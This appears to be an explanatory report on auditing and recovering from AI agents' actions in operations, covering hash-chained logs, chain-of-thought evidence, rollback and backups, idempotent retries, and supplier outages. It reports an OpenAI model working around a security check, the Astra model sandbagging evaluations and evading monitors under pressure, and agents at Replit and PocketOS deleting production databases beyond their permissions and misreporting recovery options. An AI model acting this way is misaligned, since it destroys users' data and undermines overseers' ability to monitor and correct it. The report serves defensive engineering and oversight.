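| Approved by | J. Lindqvist, on-call engineer, at 02:40:52 |
| Change | Rolled back checkout from release 418 to release 417 at 02:41:05 |
| State before | Release 418 on all 40 machines, 11.8% of requests failing |
| State after | At 02:46, release 417 on all 40 machines, 0.3% of requests failing |
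| Previous record's hash | 5fa0… |
| This record's hash | b713… |

Lindqvist approved the rollback 21 seconds after the dry run appeared. That may be enough time for a familiar fault, but someone investigating a bad rollback could ask how much of the dry run she had read.

The company should also write a shorter record before the rollback begins. Otherwise, a rollback that crashed halfway might leave no trace.

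### Keeping the log beyond the agent's reach

A log that the agent can edit is weak evidence of what the agent did. The agent could damage the log accidentally, for instance by deleting old files to free disk space or by rebuilding the environment that holds it. It could also tamper with the log on purpose. OpenAI's long-running model worked around a security check that blocked its task, and another model might similarly tamper with a log.

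The control plane should therefore write the log itself, using credentials that the agent never holds. It can send each entry to separate storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The engineers who run the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either, since an investigation may concern their own decisions.

Google requires a "complete, immutable record" of each agent's activity, and it stores every trace of AI Operator's work in one of its databases. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain what prevents someone from altering those traces.

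### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and the same text always produces the same code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

In a hash chain, each record's code depends on the previous code as well as on the record:

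h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the code stored with record i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every code from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

In a toy version, each record is a number, h(0) = 5, and H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. Suppose someone later changes record 2 from 30 to 31.

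| Record | Original value | Stored code | Value after tampering | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 | 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 30 | 59 | 31 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 58 | 45 | 65 |

The codes stop matching at record 2, so the auditor knows roughly where the tampering began. But the chain can't restore the original value, so the company also needs a backup.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can defeat the chain by recalculating every code after the altered record. They can also delete the last few records, because a shortened chain is still valid. The company can limit this by regularly copying the latest code to a system that neither the agent nor its operators control. If it does so every ten minutes, an intruder can secretly rewrite at most about ten minutes of records.

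A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the control plane wrote it, or that the control plane recorded every action. Comparing the log with independent records can help find false or missing entries. If the release system lists 212 rollbacks and the audit log has 211, someone should look for the missing entry.

Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data, and deleting it from the log would break the chain. If the company stores the data separately and puts only its hash in the log, it can delete the data without changing the log.

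### Stated reasoning as evidence

Google requires agents to log their chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works towards an answer. The log must include the signals an agent used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action, and its confidence. This helps engineers follow an investigation, but the log shows only what the model wrote, so it is weaker evidence than the control plane's record of the commands that ran.

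Suppose the agent in the sample record wrote that it had checked whether release 417 worked with the current database. If the log contains a matching query, an investigator can see what the agent found. If it doesn't, the agent may have guessed, as GPT-5 often seemed to do when Wang and colleagues tested it. Even a matching query doesn't prove that the check influenced the decision, because the agent might have chosen the rollback anyway.

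An incriminating chain of thought is more informative than an innocent one. OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it meant to work around a security check, which gave investigators something specific to investigate. The absence of such a statement would have been weak evidence of good behaviour, because a model's text doesn't necessarily include everything that affects its actions.

Chains of thought may also be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could control the content of its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the company's model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". The card defines monitorability as how much the chain of thought reveals about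 the model's misbehaviour, according to *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

OpenAI tested Astra both normally and with pressure to evade its monitors. Under pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It emphasises that the worrying findings come largely from the tests that applied this pressure.

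OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's internal monitoring reads chains of thought. If the simulation used similar monitoring, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it revealed less in its chains of thought.

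Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a related worry about looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that the technique hadn't necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would extend it until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. A company should therefore keep enough evidence of a model's actions to investigate an incident without any chain of thought.

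### Why rerunning the task may not settle it

An investigator who gives the agent the same task again may not see the same mistake, because models usually choose each token partly at random. A company can sometimes fix the seed, a number that controls the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, this only makes the same result more likely. The supplier may also have changed the model since the incident, and the live system will have changed, partly because of what the agent did.

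If the company saved what the agent read, it can rerun the task on those copies, much as Wang and colleagues tested agents on recorded incidents. This works until the agent requests something the company didn't save.

A single rerun is weak evidence of whether an agent made a mistake. If an agent makes a particular mistake one time in ten, one rerun has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and twenty independent reruns still have about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20). Reruns can help estimate how likely the mistake was, but auditors need the log to establish whether it happened.

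### Standards for tracing and identity

A company may use agents from several suppliers, and an investigator will struggle if the agents record their work differently. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for data about how software runs, is trying to solve this. It divides a task into spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Its conventions for agents and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which cover tool calls, provide some of what an investigator needs.

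| What the investigator needs | OpenTelemetry field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent ran | Agent's ID, name and version | Yes, if available |
| Which model ran | Model requested and model that answered | Yes, if available |
| Its instructions | System instructions | No |
| What it read | Input messages and tool results | No |
| What it changed | Tool name | Yes |
| What it changed | Details passed to the tool | No |
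| Who delegated or approved the task | None | No |
| State before and after | None | No |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace of the sample rollback could show that the agent used a rollback tool but not which service it rolled back. OpenTelemetry leaves out these details because they are often large or sensitive. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the details elsewhere, with separate access rules, and putting a reference in the trace. This arrangement would work well with a hash chain.

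Companies also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure how fast a service runs, but a company that keeps one trace in ten will probably lack the one it needs after an incident. A company should build its audit log separately, or at least exempt agents' changes from sampling.

The conventions aren't finished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August. A company that adopts them now may have to convert its records later.

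Work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They asked how agents could log their actions so that nobody can secretly alter the logs, and how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning that whoever authorised an action can't credibly deny it later.

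NIST may adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act with permissions someone has granted it, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify. Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. Temporary identities are less useful to a thief, but an investigator would need a record linking hundreds of them to the same agent.

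The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, is due to present NIST's next steps on 10 November 2026. NIST intends to produce a practice guide, which would help companies that want good records but wouldn't require anyone to keep them.

### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the rule that comes closest to requiring a record like the sample, though it isn't specifically about AI. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems, and Article 17 requires them to record all technology-related incidents. These duties apply regardless of who or what makes a change, so a bank that lets an agent roll back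 its payment software must be able to account for the rollback.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary training and authority and can intervene or stop the system. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

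Under the Act's 2024 text, AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component. The rule covers road traffic, the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services. The Act's preamble gives as examples monitoring water pressure and controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. On that reading, an agent that restarts a cloud service probably isn't a safety component, even if millions of people depend on the service.

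The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) says the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A California State Assembly analysis says the summaries are confidential and that amendments removed a requirement to publish the internal assessments.

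The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires similar summaries. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of incident. California uses the same thresholds. A six-hour outage of a shopping site or a deleted billing environment would normally fall far short of that level of harm.

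Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

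The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety and transparency requirements, not whether its agents did operational tasks, such as restarting servers, correctly. Agents' logs could still become evidence, because if a developer's published safety framework describes how it prevents models from getting around oversight, an auditor could ask for records showing that it does. But the law doesn't specify what those records should contain or how long developers must keep them.

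Illinois developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model told its user that it was working around a security check, so a similar episode probably wouldn't qualify.

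The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development.

These rules leave large gaps, as a few invented examples illustrate.

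| Deployment | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
| An EU bank's agent rolls back payment software | DORA |
| A model controls fire alarms in an EU data centre | The AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
| A large AI developer's agent patches its internal software | California and Illinois law, but only for catastrophic risks |
| An American retailer's agent restarts its online shop | None of them |
| A European manufacturer's agent answers staff questions about company data | Probably none of them |

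Laws on privacy or financial reporting may still require the retailer and the manufacturer to keep some records. Otherwise, each company can decide what its agent's log contains, how long to keep it and whether outsiders may read it.

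## How is damage undone after a wrong action?

After an agent takes a wrong action, a sensible order for repairing the damage is to stop the agent, revoke its credentials, use a good log to establish what it changed, restore or compensate for each change, verify the result, and let the agent resume in stages. Responders may have to overlap these steps while customers wait, but skipping one can make the others ineffective. For instance, if someone restores a database that the agent can still access, they may have to restore it again.

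### Stopping the agent safely

Stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave a system in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an agent that repairs cloud services, gives the example of an upgrade with three commands. The agent shuts down every running copy of a service, installs the new version, and starts three copies again. If an engineer stops the agent after the first command, no copy of the service is running. On the paper's severity score, where higher is worse, the system goes from 15 before the upgrade to 22 partway through and 11 at the end.

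A stop button should therefore block new changes immediately, but a change already under way should usually be finished or reversed rather than abandoned. The exception is a command that does more harm the longer it runs, such as one that wipes machines one after another. A company should decide in advance which actions to interrupt, because an engineer woken in the night may not have time to work it out.

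The stop button also has to work during an outage. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* points out that if one identity service controls the agent, the override and the backup application, all three can fail together.

A scheduler may restart a stopped agent, or a sub-agent may carry on with the same access, so the company should revoke every credential the agent could have read, including any it found by accident. But the software that finishes or reverses an interrupted change needs its own credentials, or the revocation will leave the change half-finished.

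Responders then determine what changed, using records the agent didn't write. They also have to look for later work that relied on the mistake. If an agent set a wrong price at ten o'clock, correcting it at noon doesn't fix the orders customers placed in between.

### Rollback, backup and compensation

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state that is still available, such as the previous release of a program. Restoring from backup replaces lost or damaged data with a separate copy. A compensating action offsets one that cannot be reversed, such as a refund for a payment that has gone through.

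| What the agent changed | Usual repair | What may still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Code or settings | Rollback | Data that the faulty version wrote while it was running |
| Data | Restore from backup, or cancel the deletion if the system delays it | Anything people entered after the backup |
| A payment | Compensate with a refund or a correcting entry | Fees, and a customer who went without the money for several days |
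| A sent message | Compensate with a correction | Readers who acted on the original and missed the correction |

One mistake may need several kinds of repair. Suppose an agent releases a faulty billing program that charges 300 customers twice. Rolling back the program stops further double charges, but those customers still need refunds and probably an explanation.

Restoring a whole backup also discards correct work that people have done since the backup was made. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by restoring the backup to a separate location and copying over only the missing records, although this takes longer.

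Someone has to verify the repair. Chen and colleagues' agent checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the system's components are healthy. Each check covers only part of the system, so the agent requires all three to pass. A restored database could pass them all and still be missing an afternoon's orders, so a company should also compare its data with an outside record, such as its payment provider's list of transactions.

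### How much a company can afford to lose

Companies usually set two recovery targets in advance. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent work, measured in time, that a company is prepared to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest it is prepared to be without the service.

Suppose an agent deletes a shop's order database at 14:50, and the last independent backup is from 14:00. Restoring that backup loses 50 minutes of work, or 100 orders if the shop takes 120 an hour. If engineers notice the deletion at 15:05, take 70 minutes to restore the data and spend 20 minutes checking it, the shop reopens at 16:35, an hour and 45 minutes after the deletion. If the company had aimed to reopen within two hours and lose at most 30 minutes of work, it would have met the first target but not the second.

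Hourly backups can't guarantee a 30-minute recovery point, because a deletion at 14:59 would lose the 59 minutes of work done since the 14:00 backup. An extra copy made at 14:45 would cut the loss to 14 minutes. The backup must also be independent of the original, because a copy on the same disk would be useless if it disappeared with the database.

Damage is harder to repair when nobody notices it right away. If the agent had corrupted the orders at 14:50 instead of deleting them, and nobody had noticed until 17:10, the backups from 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00 would all contain the corrupted data. The company would have to return to the 14:00 copy and either lose more than three hours of work or sort the good records from the bad. If it kept only its latest backup, it would have no clean copy.

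### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent that SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was trying out deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit told him its rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. He then posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

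Fortune (2025) described the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started the rollback himself. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about its recovery options. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback includes database changes, so he had a more reliable source than the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reports that he said customers could restore a backup with one click if the agent made a mistake. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones, which should make the same mistake less likely.

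The 2026 case did more harm. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April, Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It found a mismatched credential and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also granted permission to delete storage. With a single request, the agent deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

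*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how PocketOS founder Crane tried to recover from the deletion. He restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment provider, continued to bill them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything else.

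Railway recovered all of the data from separate disaster backups that it keeps in another location for every customer, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery.

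How the agent deleted the volume also mattered. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel the deletion. The agent used the interface meant for programs, which deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. With that delay, Crane could probably have undone the deletion himself and reopened before the weekend.

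Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence, although Crane treats these as a confession, and they didn't help recover the data. In both cases, the data survived because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy. The owners also received wrong or incomplete information about what they could recover. A company should therefore practise restoring its data before an incident, so that it knows which copies exist and how long restoring them takes.

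Not every company recovers all its data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Agents that undo their own steps

In the PocketOS case, people had to undo the damage. Chen and colleagues at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM designed STRATUS to undo damage itself. It divides the work among four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, but neither can change the system. A mitigation agent makes repairs, and an undo agent reverses any that make the problem worse. Only one agent can change the system at a time.

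Before each repair, STRATUS records the system's state and calculates its severity:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights, w₁ to w₃, reflect how much each problem matters, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS calculates the severity again. The changes stay unless the severity has increased, in which case the undo agent returns the system to its recorded state and the mitigation agent can try a different plan.

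The undo agent works from a stack, a list from which it takes the newest entry first. Each entry contains a command and the state of the affected component just before that command ran. Suppose the mitigation agent changes a service's settings twice. The undo agent reverses the second change and then the first, which restores the original settings. The opposite order would leave the service with the settings from the first change.

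STRATUS is supposed to refuse any command it can't undo, or replace it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps on 13 simulated failures from AIOpsLab, a set of test problems for operations agents. All three versions of STRATUS used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
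|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, undoing failed ones first | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first cleaned up after its failed attempt. The test covered only 13 problems, but the difference was large, and it makes sense because each failed repair leaves the next attempt with a more damaged system. The best rival agent repaired six of the 13. A newer model would probably choose the right repair sooner and have less to undo.

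STRATUS also repaired nine of 18 failures in another test set, ITBench, but this result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, it took advantage of the simulated fault disappearing when the affected program restarted. A restart would not usually fix a wrong setting or broken hardware.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the undo mechanism may not cover an application's own data or its interactions with the outside world. If a faulty service charges a customer's card, restoring the earlier version of the service doesn't return the money. Their rules may also miss some destructive commands. STRATUS also assumes that no other agent is making changes. If an engineer changes the same settings on a live system during a repair, the undo could erase that work.

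The severity score can also miss damage. If an agent corrupted customers' addresses, it might not set off an alert, so STRATUS would keep the change. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate values hidden because other agents don't act on them, but customers would still experience the worse service.

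More recent research tries to limit the repairs an agent can attempt. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a system in which agents must build every repair from seven basic operations. Before running a repair, a small trusted program checks its scope and whether it conflicts with other work. If the program rejects the repair, it returns the reason, and the agent gets up to three attempts. These checks reduce the danger of simultaneous changes, but an agent can still choose a permitted repair that doesn't help.

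*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, found that the evidence for reversible agent actions and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Companies should therefore treat automatic undo as an addition to their independent backups.

### Microsoft's outage and the danger of retrying

Retrying can also do damage after an outage that no agent caused. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online was down for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the software on the gateway servers that direct users' traffic. The defect caused no trouble until maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use reached its daily peak. As servers failed, the system redirected their traffic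 to others, which then failed too.

Recovery was slow for two reasons, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, and its normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse such an old change. Requests had also built up during the outage, and they overwhelmed servers as soon as the servers came back online. Engineers had to repair the servers in groups and restore traffic gradually. ThousandEyes reported that Microsoft blamed a similar outage in November 2024 on a change that produced a flood of retries.

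Agents could make this worse because they can all retry the moment a service responds. If 6,000 agents each have one unfinished request and all retry within a minute, the service receives 100 extra requests a second. The rate falls below two a second if each agent waits a random time of up to an hour. A company can build this delay into its harness so that it doesn't depend on each agent's judgement.

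Retrying is sometimes the right response. Exchange Online normally tries to deliver a delayed message for 24 hours, and Microsoft extended this to 48 so that messages wouldn't bounce. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma* reports that all the queued business email arrived. Some messages to personal accounts that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, but their senders received a notice.

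The outage also delayed searches of audit logs in Purview, a Microsoft compliance tool. A company that needed those logs to find out what its agents had left unfinished might have had to wait, which is a good reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

Microsoft now wants to resolve future global incidents within an hour, Landymore reports, which amounts to a recovery time objective. It plans to use agents to speed up diagnosis, but that won't be enough, because repairs can still take hours once the problem is diagnosed. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* puts the first successful repair of part of the system at 07:20 on 13 November, about 15 hours after the outage began. Service took almost nine more hours to return, partly because engineers had to take each server out, restart it, install the repair, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft also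 plans to give different services separate gateway capacity by March 2027, which should help contain the next failure.

### One purchase order, sent twice

When service returns after an interruption, an agent may also not know which of its actions succeeded. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical hospital purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent never receives the confirmation. Its record still shows the order as unfinished, so it sends the order again when the connection returns.

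An idempotent request prevents a duplicate order because it has the same effect whether the agent sends it once or several times. The agent attaches a unique key to the order, and the supplier stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the supplier returns the stored result instead of creating a new order. The table follows an invented order for 200 boxes of gloves at $10 a box.

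| Time | Ordinary request | Idempotent request |
|---|---|---|
| 16:18 | The agent orders 200 boxes | The agent orders 200 boxes with key H-204 |
| 16:19 | The supplier creates order 5501 | The supplier creates order 5501 and stores it under H-204 |
| 16:20 | The connection drops before the confirmation arrives | The connection drops before the confirmation arrives |
| 18:00 | The agent sends the order again | The agent sends the order again with key H-204 |
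| 18:01 | The supplier creates order 5502 | The supplier finds H-204 and returns order 5501 |
| Result | 400 boxes and a bill for $4,000 | 200 boxes and a bill for $2,000 |

The key has to stay the same when the order is retried. An agent that starts a new session after the outage might treat the order as a new task and generate a new key, and the supplier would then ship a second batch. The harness should therefore create the key before the agent sends the order and save it somewhere that survives a restart.

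Suppliers don't usually keep keys forever. If this supplier deleted them after 24 hours and the outage lasted until the following evening, a retry would create a duplicate. Even a stored key wouldn't stop the agent from duplicating an order that an employee had placed by telephone in the meantime, or from ordering gloves the hospital no longer wants. After a long outage, the agent should look up the order in the supplier's records and confirm that the order's approval is still valid before sending it again.

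Compensating actions need the same care. If the hospital cancels the duplicate order and the supplier's refund request times out, retrying the request without a key could pay the refund twice.

### Turning the failure into a test

Before an agent gets its access back, the company should turn the failure into a test, as OpenAI did before restoring access to its long-running model. Engineers can use the log to recreate the incident in an isolated copy of the system and run the old version of the agent there. If the old version never repeats the mistake, the test probably leaves out something that caused it.

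A test based on the PocketOS deletion would give the agent a mismatched credential and leave a powerful access token in an unrelated file. To pass, the agent would have to find a harmless repair or stop and ask. The test should check whether the production data still exists rather than rely on the agent's report. Engineers should also vary the credential, the files and the available commands, because an agent might learn to avoid one deletion and still carry out a similar one. They should include ordinary tasks too, so that an agent can't pass by refusing to do anything. The agent should have to pass many times, because its behaviour varies from run to run.

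*AOI* (2026) describes a system that turns operations agents' failed trajectories into training signals. A company that does this needs to keep some cases out of training, or it won't know whether the agent has learned a general lesson or memorised the answers.

Tests also have to cover the route that led to the failure. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that the company had tests for this. Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own agent, but Cursor's agent deleted the database by sending a request directly to Railway's API. Railway should also test the new 48-hour delay by deleting a volume through the API and recovering it, since the delay has to work with any company's agent.

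Eurasia Review suggests that a hospital test a purchasing agent by asking the vendor to simulate an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation. An employee checks the order through another channel, and then the agent reconnects. The agent passes if the hospital ends up with exactly one authorised purchase. The hospital should also confirm that it can stop the agent from spending while still letting it read records and prepare drafts.

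That separation lets the company restore access in stages. After the Microsoft outage, Hamilton's city council in New Zealand kept its online counters closed over the weekend, although Microsoft's systems were already coming back, and reopened them one at a time after checking each. An agent could regain its authority in the same way, under rules like Google's progressive authorisation. The hospital's agent could go back to drafting orders on the first day, because a duplicate draft does no harm.

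## What happens when the model is unavailable or changes?

A company that delegates work to a model depends on the model's supplier. Even an accurate, well-supervised agent that is easy to stop can suddenly become unavailable because of a network fault or a government order. The supplier can also change the model, or the software around it, while the agent is partway through a job. A company needs to plan for outages, unannounced drops in quality, scheduled retirements, and withdrawals by the supplier or a government.

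### Outages

On 23 July 2026, some users got errors from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. In its incident report, OpenAI (2026) blames an outside infrastructure provider. During routine network maintenance, the provider's maintenance system extended the work to more devices than intended, which removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour after the errors started. The provider restored the routes, but its automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks then started dropping traffic in more regions. The last services recovered 6 hours and 42 minutes after the incident began.

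Two days later, an incompatible configuration update broke an internal OpenAI service that handles logins, among other things. Engineers rolled it back in under an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), a bug in the deployment system then let an automated process reinstall the same configuration, and the engineers had to roll it back again.

An outage can also look like a customer exceeding its usage limit. On 2 June, a service that enforces usage limits malfunctioned, and customers' requests to Codex returned the error code for too many requests (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer who got that error might have slowed down the company's agents or paid for a bigger allowance, but neither would have helped. In all three incidents, ChatGPT, the API and Codex had trouble at the same time, so switching from one OpenAI product to another wasn't a dependable workaround.

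It's hard to say how often a model is unavailable to a typical customer. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), compiled from OpenAI's status page, shows at least one open incident during 54 per cent of the hours in June and 1 per cent of those in August. These figures don't measure downtime, because an open incident may affect only a few customers. OpenAI's own availability figures combine all types of customer, model and error, so an individual customer's availability may differ, according to a notice on its status page, *Increased error rates on Codex Cloud*. A company that wants to know how reliable its supplier is should therefore count its own failed requests.

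### Falls in quality

Staff notice an outage quickly because the agent stops, but they may miss a drop in quality because the agent keeps answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses had made the program look frozen. It told users, and most kept the new default. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

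On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. Such a bug would be especially bad in operations, where a session can easily sit idle for an hour waiting for an engineer's approval.

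On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final replies under 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

At least one of these changes was in effect for about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first tell the complaints from the usual ones, partly because each change affected different users at different times. The reasoning bug had got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty pull requests and gave it the surrounding code, the tool found the bug with Opus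 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

Customers had to work out for themselves that something was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". *Mystery solved* (2026), an anonymous repost of a press article, reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing more than 234,000 tool calls. Few customers have that many sessions, or someone with the time to examine them.

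Even a careful customer could miss a small drop in accuracy when the model changes. Suppose an agent handles 250 incidents a month and its accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent. It would get seven or eight fewer right each month, but chance alone typically moves the total by about five in either direction. By the usual statistical standards, the customer would need about 1,800 separate test cases for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. It could use fewer if it ran the same cases on both versions.

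The spring changes didn't affect the API, so a company that called Claude from its own harness avoided them. But API users were exposed in August 2025, when Anthropic changed the software that runs its models and some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers for 56.5 hours. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, points out that the version number didn't change. The incident was part of a bad few weeks, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes to infrastructure bugs. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but an accidental drop in quality harms the agent's work just as much as a deliberate one.

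### Scheduled retirements

OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October 2026 for people who sign in with a subscription. API customers could keep using it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. The plan was public by 17 September, when Jin (2026) reported it in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, so subscribers had about four weeks to prepare.

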